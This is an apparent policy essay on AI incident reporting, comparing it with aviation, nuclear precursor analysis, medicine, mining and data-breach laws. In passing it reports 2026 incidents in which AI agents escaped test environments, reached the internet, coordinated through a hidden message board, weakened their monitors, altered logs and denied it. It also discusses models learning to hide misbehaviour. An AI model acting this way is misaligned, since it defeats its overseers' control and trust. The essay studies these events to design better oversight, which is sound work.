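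The NTSB then made 33 recommendations to the FAA. By September 2026 it had judged 11 of the agency's responses unacceptable, according to *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (Ryan, 2026). One of those responses concerned whether to require cockpit technology that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The NTSB had found that a collision-avoidance system using this technology could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

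*Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, argues that voluntary reporting systems work only when people believe a report will bring a meaningful response. A regulator that collects AI incident reports and ignores them may therefore lose future reports as well as the lessons in those it already has.

### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that reporting systems can aim to help people learn from incidents or to hold companies responsible for them, but few do both, because people who fear punishment report less.

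Most of the industries handle this with more than one channel. Companies must report the most serious harms, usually to a regulator that knows who they are and can act against them. Near misses more often go through voluntary channels that protect the reporter, and an agency without enforcement powers may run them, as NASA does for the FAA. Wei and Heim note that such agencies also have less reason to avoid bad news than a regulator, which may fear that a long list of incidents will make it look incompetent.

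The American AI laws mostly set up compulsory reporting and leave out voluntary reporting. None of them promises, as the FAA does, that officials will not use a report to punish whoever filed it.

Clear definitions were also common in systems that worked. When the US road-safety regulator was vague about which defect documents carmakers had to provide, carmakers denied that problems were defects or affected safety, and one later issued a voluntary recall for the same problems. Wei and Heim, like Arnold and Llerena, suggest that AI developers could send a brief notice first and add details later.

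The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and hired NASA to run its reporting system, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. The comparison with aviation suggests that the attitudes of companies and workers may matter as much as confidentiality or a neutral operator.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers have been reluctant to share technical information with competitors. Unions, which help run some of the airline programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. Airlines were willing to share information with the FAA because the two had a close relationship, but a similar relationship in AI could give companies too much influence over their regulator.

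Their review is better evidence of which designs are common than of which ones prevent accidents. They deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting, and they did not compare the costs and benefits of having a reporting system at all. A feature shared by several long-lived systems may be useful, or regulators may have copied it from one another.

### Which of the conditions does frontier AI have?

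Aviation and nuclear power had advantages that helped turn reports into safer machines. Frontier AI has some of them.

| Condition | Aviation and nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent use, which reveals many small failures | About 45,000 flights a day under FAA control; more than 800,000 reactor-hours a year in the US | Yes. A single OpenAI test involved more than 1,000 agents |
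| Designs that stay in use for years | Aircraft and reactors often run for decades | Mostly no. Anthropic released a successor to Claude Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks |
| A regulator that can stop operations | The FAA can ground aircraft; the NRC can close a plant | Partly. The EU's AI Office can have a model restricted or withdrawn; the state offices that receive reports cannot |
| A shared interest in safety among companies | Strong, especially among nuclear operators after 1979 | Partly. Six developers exchange safety information, but they also compete to build the most capable models |
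| Protection for people who report | Limited immunity for pilots; unions take part in airline programmes | Partly. Some state laws protect certain employees, but none offers comparable immunity |
| Investigators or inspectors with independent access | The NTSB investigates accidents; the NRC keeps inspectors at each plant | No, except by invitation or through the AI Office's new powers to demand access |

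The short life of each model is the hardest of these gaps to close. A lesson about one aircraft type can protect thousands of flights a day for decades. Even in aviation, a changed design can fail in ways that earlier experience did not reveal, as the Boeing 737 MAX did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It lists AI's fast and uncertain development among the standard objections to the comparison, along with disagreement about the risks. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, everyone knew that a meltdown was the event to avoid.

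But many AI incidents involve more than the model. The Hugging Face breach also depended on the test environment, the agents' internet access and managers who did not know what another team had seen. Developers will probably keep using similar environments, permissions and monitoring for several generations of models, so lessons about them could stay useful for much longer than lessons about one model's behaviour. Incident reports are more likely to be useful if they describe these conditions in detail.

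It is harder to judge whether AI companies share an interest in safety. A catastrophe at one could bring harsh regulation to all of them, which gives them a reason to help one another, much as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. But nuclear operators in 1979 could share maintenance advice without losing customers, while an AI developer that explains how its agents escaped may also reveal to competitors how it makes them so capable.

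Legislators could supply most of the other conditions by creating an independent investigator, protecting people who report honest mistakes and letting a regulator halt a dangerous model. The NRC had such powers before Three Mile Island, and the FAA had them before the Potomac collision, so an AI regulator might still not use them in time.

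## What disclosure did in medicine, mining and data security

In aviation and nuclear power, too many things changed at once for anyone to isolate the effect of incident reports. Researchers have measured five other kinds of disclosure more directly. Some compared reports with a fuller record of events, and others compared states or companies that had to disclose with those that did not. The results range from fewer injured miners to worse care for the sickest heart patients.

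Three factors account for much of the difference: whether anyone can tell when a report is missing, whether the people who read the report can penalize whoever is responsible, and whether a company or a doctor can improve the published figures without making anyone safer.

| Disclosure | Can anyone detect an omission? | Can a reader impose a cost? | Easy to game? | Measured result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
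| Hospital staff report harm to patients | Only by reading patients' charts | Sometimes | Yes, by staying silent | Staff reported about 1% of harmful events |
| Doctors report side effects of medicines | Rarely | Yes, a regulator can act against the medicine | Less so, because many people can report | About 6% of reactions reported, but some dangerous products withdrawn |
| Mine owners publish safety violations | Yes, inspectors record the violations | Yes, investors can sell | Hard | Violations down 11%, injuries down 13% |
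| Companies disclose data breaches | Sometimes | Regulators can; customers seldom do | Partly | Estimates for identity theft range from no lasting change to a fall of about 10% |
| States publish surgeons' death rates | Mostly | Yes, patients can go elsewhere | Yes, by choosing patients | Healthier patients gained slightly; sicker ones did worse |

### Can anyone tell when a report is missing?

Harm from hospital care usually leaves traces in the patient's chart, whether or not anyone files an incident report. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) checked incident reports against the charts of 795 adults admitted to three large American teaching hospitals in October 2004. Trained reviewers searched each chart for clues, such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and a doctor decided whether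 care had harmed the patient.

The chart review found 354 harmful events. An automated search of the codes assigned at discharge found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4, or about 1% of the combined total of 393. These hospitals had invested heavily in safety and won outside recognition for it, so ordinary hospitals probably don't do much better. Severity made little difference to whether events were reported. The chart reviewers found four events in which a patient died, and the voluntary reports included none of them, according to a breakdown in American Medical News (2011).

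Some harm went unreported for reasons other than concealment. Classen and colleagues counted all harm from medical care, including unpreventable complications, which staff may not think of as incidents. Many staff are also too busy to file reports. In AHRQ PSNet's *Conversation with David C. Classen, MD, MS*, Classen said that most health care workers "won't take the time".

Later research found a similar gap. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review in which voluntary reporting found about 4% as many events as this kind of chart review. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* gives a range of 2% to 8%.

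Because so few events are reported, a hospital's managers can learn almost nothing about safety from the number of reports. If staff report 1% of harmful events one year and 2% the next, the number of reports doubles even though patients are no worse off. National systems have the same problem. In 2003 the National Health Service opened a system in England and Wales that eventually collected about two million reports a year and used them to issue safety alerts. But researchers at Imperial College London analysed nearly six million of its reports in 2015 and found no link between how many incidents a hospital reported and its death rate.

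The frontier AI laws do poorly on this test. An outside victim such as Hugging Face may notice an attack, but when an incident stays inside a company, the state will usually learn of an omission only if an employee speaks up.

An outside auditor could check the incidents an AI developer reported against the logs of what its agents did, which are the closest equivalent to patients' charts. Reading a random sample would not work as well as it did in hospitals, where about a third of admissions involved a harmful event. If one agent session in 10,000 contained an incident, a random sample of 800 sessions would have only about an 8% chance of including one. The auditor would need software to search all the logs for clues, such as a disabled monitor or an unexpected connection to the internet, and people to investigate what it found.

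### Why a few reports about a medicine can be enough

Doctors also fail to report most side effects of medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for harmful reactions, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The median was still 85% among studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked under-reporting to what health workers know and believe about reporting.

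Yet these reports have helped remove dangerous products from the market. In July 1999, American health officials recommended suspending a new vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in children, after receiving 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. Further studies confirmed the danger, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Two years later, Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin after regulators received reports of 31 American deaths from severe muscle breakdown.

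A system that misses 94% of cases can still work because thousands of doctors use the same product. Suppose a drug injures 200 people, and each injury independently has a 6% chance of being reported. The regulator can expect 12 reports, and the chance that it receives none is

0.94^200 ≈ 0.000004,

or about one in 240,000. If there are only three injuries, the chance of receiving no report is 0.94^3, or 83%.

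Serious AI incidents inside a developer are more like the three injuries, because they are few and the same managers decide whether to report each one. Harm from a model that millions of people use is more like a drug's side effects, because many unconnected people could report it. California's portal accepts such reports, but officials don't have to review them and could miss a pattern among them.

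### Can the reader impose a cost?

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a provision in that year's Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking. It required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to list serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports. If a government inspector found an imminent danger, most of them also had to tell investors within four business days.

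All of this information was already public. The government's mine safety agency had published violations on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and investors could not easily work out a parent company's overall record because its mines often belonged to subsidiaries.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. The most detailed figures come from a 2016 draft, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, which covers 151 companies. After the rule took effect, inspectors issued about 11% fewer citations per inspection hour at the affected mines, relative to the others. Injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity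 fell by about 0.9%, which suggests the mines gave up some output for safety.

The disaster might have made large, well-known companies more careful even without the rule. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at an earlier law that Congress passed in 2006, after other mining deaths, and that applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded to that law in the same way. Minor citations did not rise, so inspectors did not seem to be sparing the affected companies by recording serious violations as minor ones. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so some of the fall could be under-reporting, but inspectors write the citations, and those fell by a similar amount.

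Pressure from investors is a likely reason for the change. When a company disclosed an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Managers may also have been embarrassed, since senior executives had to sign quarterly reports that included the safety record. The study can't show how much each reason mattered.

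Data breach laws were supposed to work in a similar way. California's took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had a law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen or exposed their personal data. Legislators expected people to protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and companies to improve their security to avoid embarrassment and lost business.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, tested the laws' effect using consumers' reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could estimate how identity theft changed after adoption while allowing for lasting differences between states and national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.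 The result seems to depend on the data and method. The same team's earlier analysis, which ended in 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

The benefit may also have faded. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found a similar early fall in identity theft, from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period to 2019. They also did not find that the laws reduced the number or size of breaches, though other researchers who compared individual firms did find fewer breaches.

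Breach counts are hard to interpret because a disclosure law also changes how many breaches become public. If companies disclosed 40 of 100 breaches before a law and 40 of 50 after it, researchers would count 40 both times and miss that breaches had halved. Romanosky and colleagues therefore studied identity theft instead of breaches. California's yearly summaries of AI incidents will have the same problem.

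Customers, at least, do not seem to punish companies much for data breaches. In September 2014, the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that hackers had been stealing card details from Home Depot, an American hardware chain, for months. The company later estimated that they took 56 million card numbers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined debit card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. Of these stores, 188 had a Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, within three miles, so angry customers could easily switch. The other 114 had no Lowe's that close.

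Hydari and colleagues found no sign that the first group lost sales relative to the second. Their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a loss of about 16%, but their estimate for customer visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any customers who stopped shopping at both groups of stores.

State laws differ in whom a company must tell about a data breach, and this may matter more than whether customers are angry. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimates the effect of each type of provision separately. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a mix of states that had not, weighted to match the adopting state's earlier record of identity theft.

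| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
| --- | --- |
| Notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Meet a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Disclose stolen encrypted data if the thief can decrypt it | −11.5% |
| Let consumers sue | −3.4% |
| Disclose even breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

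Notifying a regulator or a credit agency seems to help more than notifying consumers alone. Kesari attributes this to these bodies having more expertise and resources than an ordinary customer, and to regulators being able to investigate and recover money for victims. Readers should not add the figures together, since states often have several of these provisions. Kesari also warns that the data cover only about twenty years and include only the thefts that people reported. Vaaler and Greenwood found no effect on breaches from any type of law they studied, so the advantage of notifying a regulator is plausible but unsettled.

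Kesari's result on deadlines supports fixed deadlines like those in the frontier AI rules. It is weaker evidence on whether 72 hours is better than 15 days, because most of the deadlines in the study were between 45 and 90 days.

Frontier AI incident reports go to officials, but in the American states those officials have few ways to put pressure on developers, since they can't order a fix as the European AI Office can. The reports are confidential, so investors and customers can't respond to them.

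Legislators could copy the mining rule by requiring publicly traded developers to list serious incidents in their financial reports. Short, standardised entries would reveal less to attackers than full incident reports and would let investors compare companies. But the mining rule required companies to report facts that government inspectors had already established. An AI company would decide for itself which incidents were serious, and the prospect of a fall in its share price would give it a reason to classify fewer of them that way.

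### Can a company improve the figures without becoming safer?

A disclosure rule can do harm even when powerful people read the reports and few reports are missing. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery, in which a surgeon creates a new route for blood around blocked arteries. New York added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were.

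The adjustment could use only what was in the data, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows more. A simplified example without adjustment shows why surgeons might be tempted to turn patients away. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 lower-risk patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. Three of the 120 patients die, a rate of 2.5%. If the surgeon refuses the high-risk patients, the published rate falls to 1%. But if 20% of the refused patients die without the operation, total deaths rise from three to five.

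Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994, comparing changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Earlier studies had mostly counted deaths among patients who had the operation, which left out those whom surgeons had refused. Dranove and colleagues followed about 1.8 million heart attack patients, whether or not they had an operation. They chose this group because people having a heart attack usually go to the nearest hospital, which can't easily turn them away.

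After the reports came out, the patients who received bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than earlier bypass patients, by 4% to 5% on a measure based on how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, though heart attack patients as a whole were no healthier. Surgeons performed more bypass operations, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients.

Those patients benefited slightly. Among patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, the share who were readmitted with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. One version of the analysis also found more deaths in this group, but another did not. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by 3% to 4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

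In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass operations because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

The report cards also did some good. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The study covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have improved more later. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke that found report cards led to both better care and more selection of patients.

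Many states' breach laws let a company stay silent if it concludes that a breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. Companies could abuse this exemption, but Kesari estimated that identity theft reports rose by about 5% in states without it. One possible reason is that people who receive many unimportant notices stop reading them, as some critics of the laws had predicted. Another is that the extra notices made people more likely to report thefts that would have happened anyway, but Kesari found little evidence for this. Closing a loophole therefore does not always help, particularly if it leads people to miss important notices among trivial ones.

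The American AI laws are easy to game because developers choose many of their own tests. Developers can also keep an alarming model out of the public transparency reports by using it only internally, much as a surgeon kept a high-risk patient out of the published death rate.

Regulators could reduce this problem as Dranove and colleagues did, by looking at every case in which the danger could arise. For frontier AI, that would mean assessing every model above the legal threshold, including those that only the developer's staff and agents use. Regulators could start with the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that the state laws require.

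## Can small failures warn of a catastrophe that has never happened?

Even a complete and honest record of AI incidents would help prevent a catastrophe only if the incidents had something in common with it. Near-miss reporting rests on the theory that serious and minor accidents have the same causes. Minor accidents are far more common, so people can count them, find out why they happen and fix the causes before anybody dies. Safety researchers have argued about this theory for decades.

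### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known version of the idea that small accidents can warn of serious ones in 1931. He estimated that out of every 330 similar accidents, 300 hurt nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have concluded that halving a company's minor accidents will also halve its serious ones.

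Heinrich's numbers are poorly supported. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, searched for the original data and could not find them. He also found that Heinrich kept changing his description of the 330 accidents without explanation. In the first edition of Heinrich's book they all had the same cause, and by the third they were of the same kind and involved the same person. In Manuele's example, a construction worker backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio would give the worker a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt. Heinrich also counted almost any injury that needed more than first aid as "major", so his triangle was never mainly about deaths.

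Insurance data also suggest that serious accidents do not decline at the same rate as minor ones. American workers' compensation claims became about 55% less frequent between 1991 and 2008, but Manuele shows that the smallest claims declined fastest. Between 1999 and 2003, claims above $50,000 declined only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

The best evidence for the triangle comes from American mines. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) used records from 27,466 mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's nonfatal incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. After adjusting for hours worked, the study found that each permanently disabling injury raised the probability of a fatal event by 37%, and each near miss raised it by 2%. The number of injuries that led to days off work did not reliably predict deaths, but the total number of days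 lost or restricted did. Mines with more than 100 such days in a year were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal event the next year as mines with none.

The near misses in this study were fairly alarming. Mines had to report things like unplanned roof falls, explosions, and fires that burned for more than 30 minutes, even if nobody was hurt. Their severity may be why near misses predicted deaths better than many injuries did. Krause, a safety consultant quoted in The Safety Mag, compares a worker bruised by falling off a railcar with one bruised by bumping into somebody in a hallway. The injury records look identical, but only the first worker could easily have died.

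*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) points out that Heinrich's theory makes two separate claims, that minor incidents outnumber serious ones in a regular pattern and that both have similar causes. The mining data support a version of the first claim but raise doubts about the second. Roof falls made up 73% of near misses but only 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyor belts, caused 29% of deaths but less than 1% of near misses. Frequent roof falls may still be a useful warning that a mine is badly run, but repairing the roofs won't prevent deaths from powered haulage.

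### Weighing near misses in nuclear power

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, rates near misses by how close they came to damaging a reactor's core. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has done this since 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers first discard about 85% of the event reports that plants send in. For events that need a detailed analysis, analysts mark the failed parts in a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that enough of the remaining safeguards would also have failed for the core to be damaged.

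Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and needs at least one of two emergency generators. If each generator independently fails 5% of the time, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If one is already broken, the chance rises to 5%. As long as one generator works, the two cases might look the same from outside because the lights stay on, but a total loss of power was 20 times more likely in the second.

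The NRC calls an event a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least about one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. For the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, which foreshadowed Three Mile Island, the probability was about one in a thousand. The highest probability on the NRC's list is 40%, for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks.

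Analysts can then add the probabilities together. If a country's reactors have ten events in a year, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going on to disaster, the total is

10 × 0.001 = 0.01 expected accidents.

If every year were like that one, the country could expect about one accident a century. The sum is valid even if the events are not independent, because expected values always add. But if one of the ten events had been as dangerous as the Browns Ferry fire, the total would be 0.409, nearly all of it from that event. Real totals are also lopsided. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk.

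This method can detect a change in risk long before a count of accidents could. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that analysts estimated the rate of severe core damage at 0.0023 per reactor per year for 1969–79, but only 0.00016 for 1980–81, after the Three Mile Island accident had led to many improvements. At the earlier rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would still have had a 63% chance of going two years without severe core damage, so two years without it would have been weak evidence that the risk was low. However, the estimates depend on the accuracy of the models, and Sattison warns against reading long-term trends into them because the methods kept changing.

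### What the same calculation would need for AI

If an AI agent escaped a test environment and reached the internet, an analyst estimating how close this came to catastrophe would have to list what else needed to go wrong. The agent might also have needed to pursue something seriously harmful, be capable of achieving it, and avoid being stopped in time. The analyst would then need a probability for each step, given that the earlier steps had happened.

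Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails to start because operators have tested similar pumps many times. Nobody has a comparable record of escaped agents. If the analyst knows only that each of the three probabilities is between 0.1% and 10%, their product could be anywhere from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The analyst could justifiably ignore the incident at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would be a significant precursor by nuclear standards.

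AI failures are also harder to treat as independent. Nuclear risk models allow for two generators failing for the same reason, but hundreds of agents running on one AI model may all share the same flaw. If a developer uses another copy of that model to monitor them, the monitor may have the flaw too.

Sattison's other requirements for a precursor programme include a mature understanding of how accidents unfold and a steady supply of complete reports. Even the NRC, which has mandatory reporting, identified one of its ten precursors for 2024 through an inspection finding for which the plant had issued no event report. The American state AI laws do not require companies to report which safeguards were still working when an incident ended. An analyst would need to know what had prevented greater harm, and Tsipursky's *AI near misses* proposes a public register for Australia in which each entry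 would state this.

Officials don't need to wait for perfect data. The NRC's first models were crude. They consisted of two standard sets of diagrams, one for each main type of reactor, and covered four ways an accident could begin. AI officials could start by ranking incidents by how many independent safeguards remained, which doesn't require exact probabilities. Developers could also measure some probabilities directly, for example by instructing agents to attempt a harmless escape and recording how often monitors detected the attempt.

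Two features of the nuclear method would be useful immediately. The NRC analyses degraded equipment even when nothing has happened, and Wei and Heim similarly distinguish a hazard in an AI system from an incident that results from it. A test environment with an unguarded route to the internet could therefore count as a precursor before any agent used it. NRC analysts also search for faults that overlapped in time, because two tolerable faults can be dangerous together. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had both a hidden message board and internet access, but nobody responsible for restarting the tests had connected the two.

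### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. According to the final report of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the liquid was 158 feet deep at one point while the control system showed 7.9 feet. It overflowed into a drum, which filled rapidly and released the liquid from its stack like a geyser (CSB, 2025). The explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

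EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that BP's improving injury rates gave its executives a false sense of security. They were measuring personal safety, which covers accidents such as slips and falls, while process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control, got much less attention. Carolyn Merritt, chairman of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's directors and senior managers either never received process safety information or failed to respond to it, according to Claims Journal (2007).

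Federal workplace inspectors made a similar mistake by concentrating on sites with high injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* records only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

Five years after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to celebrate seven years in which no one had missed a day of work because of an injury. EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored* reports that investigators again found the companies had focused on worker injuries instead of the dangers of drilling, and that one investigator saw an "eerie resemblance"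 to Texas City.

These disasters are strong evidence against using minor injuries to judge the risk of a major accident. They are weaker evidence against precursors in general, because the right kind of warning existed in both cases. The CSB's report on Texas City describes earlier incidents involving the same drum and problems with the tower during previous startups. In 2002, a study had warned of a major accident at the site, and one of the risks identified for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". In December 2009, four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the crew of another Transocean rig in the North Sea narrowly survived a similar loss of well control, but the lesson did not reach the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

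An AI company could make BP's mistake by tracking how often its chatbot gives offensive or inaccurate answers. Those figures might improve every month while its agents became harder to contain. Most of the state laws' categories have the same weakness because they focus on injuries, while the federal definition of a control incident is closer to process safety.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

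The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that, in some technologies, no amount of learning from small failures would prevent large ones. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying Three Mile Island, he identified two dangerous properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time to intervene. He argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that no one foresaw, and that adding safeguards may increase the danger by complicating the system.

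Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability organisations treated small anomalies as signs of deeper trouble, trained constantly and let junior staff stop an operation, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck can halt a landing. The researchers concluded that good organisation can make up for much of a technology's danger.

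The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This history is particularly relevant because an accidental nuclear war has never happened, so near misses are the main evidence about it. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. Sagan had expected the evidence to favour the high-reliability view but found more support for Perrow's. He also found that military organisations often played down their near misses, which limited what they could learn.

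Large groups of AI agents have at least one of Perrow's properties, because they can interact in unexpected ways. Nobody at OpenAI planned for agents in separate environments to set up a message board. Agents also act quickly, but AI testing is less tightly coupled than nuclear power for now, because a company can usually pause a test with little disruption, while operators can't instantly cool a hot reactor. The coupling will tighten if companies and governments come to depend on agents that they can't switch off without serious disruption.

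Wei and Heim take Perrow's theory to imply that severe AI incidents are inevitable over time, and see this as a reason to build reporting systems. Perrow himself thought that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their accidents could be so destructive, and critics who want to halt frontier AI development could apply the same reasoning. The high-reliability research offers only limited reassurance, because the organisations it describes put safety well ahead of speed and ran technologies they had known for years. Frontier developers are racing one another with technology they do not fully understand.

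### Does AI differ in kind?

Critics have three further reasons to doubt that AI incidents can warn of a catastrophe. One is that AI systems become more capable between one incident and the next. Suppose ten agents escape in a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, so the expected number of disasters is 0.01. The next year, better controls reduce the escapes to five, but more capable models raise the chance to one in a hundred. The expected number is now

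5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

The number of incidents has halved, but the risk is five times as high. A regulator would have to reassess the danger of each kind of incident whenever a new model came out.

Another concern is that a capable AI system, unlike a worn pump, might hide its failures. If a developer retrains a model each time it catches the model misbehaving, the model may learn to behave well or to misbehave only when nobody will notice. Incidents would become rarer in both cases. This concern is serious, but it applies less to models that are still bad at hiding. Developers will probably catch a model trying to deceive people before it becomes good at deception, unless the ability and the inclination arrive together in one large jump. The altered logs and the false denial in OpenAI's 2026 incidents may be early examples of such deception, and developers should treat them as warnings even though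 they did little harm.

The most fundamental objection is that nobody could learn from an irreversible first catastrophe, so every lesson would have to come from milder events. A clean record would also be weak evidence of safety. Ten years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 26% a year. And people who look back will always find that no event has wiped them out yet, however likely one was.

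Yet this objection also makes precursors more valuable, because if nobody can learn from the catastrophe itself, near misses and deliberate tests are the only direct experience available. The objection also doesn't apply to every AI catastrophe. An attack that killed 100 people would meet the American legal definition, but many people would survive and could investigate it.

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence that milder events can be informative. GovAI notes that even limited, voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons for building safer systems, though they left important questions unanswered. Agents reached the internet from environments that should have been closed, communicated when they were supposed to work alone, and weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. Developers can fix each of these failures without first knowing why the agents behaved that way. For example,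 closing a network route stops both an agent trying to cheat on a test and an equally capable agent trying to escape for good.

A barrier that holds today's model may not hold a more capable successor. So although incident reports can show that a barrier is inadequate, a lack of incidents can't show that it will keep working. Developers would have to retest their barriers with each new model.

### Which catastrophes are likely to give warning?

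The answer depends on how the catastrophe would happen. The judgements in this table follow from the evidence above, but nobody can check them against actual AI catastrophes.

| Route to catastrophe | Are precursors likely? | What they might look like | What could happen without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse in a cyberattack | Yes | Smaller attacks, failed intrusions, blocked requests | A skilled group saves a new method for one large attack |
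| Misuse to make a biological weapon | Some | Suspicious requests, ways around safeguards | A group works in secret with a model on its own computers |
| Accident | Yes | Agents that exceed their permissions, delete data or disrupt services | Many organisations install the same faulty model at once |
| Gradual loss of control | Yes, at first | Escapes, disabled monitors, unauthorised cooperation between agents | People get used to the warnings, or agents learn to hide them |
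| Sudden loss of control | Few or none | Signs of deception in tests | A model behaves well until it can succeed |

Incident reporting works best for accidents. An agent that makes mistakes has no reason to hide them, and companies use agents so often that most kinds of mistake should show up on a small scale first. The main exception is a fault that stays dormant until some rare condition triggers it everywhere. Officials could look for this risk by asking how many critical services rely on the same model, even if that model has caused no trouble.

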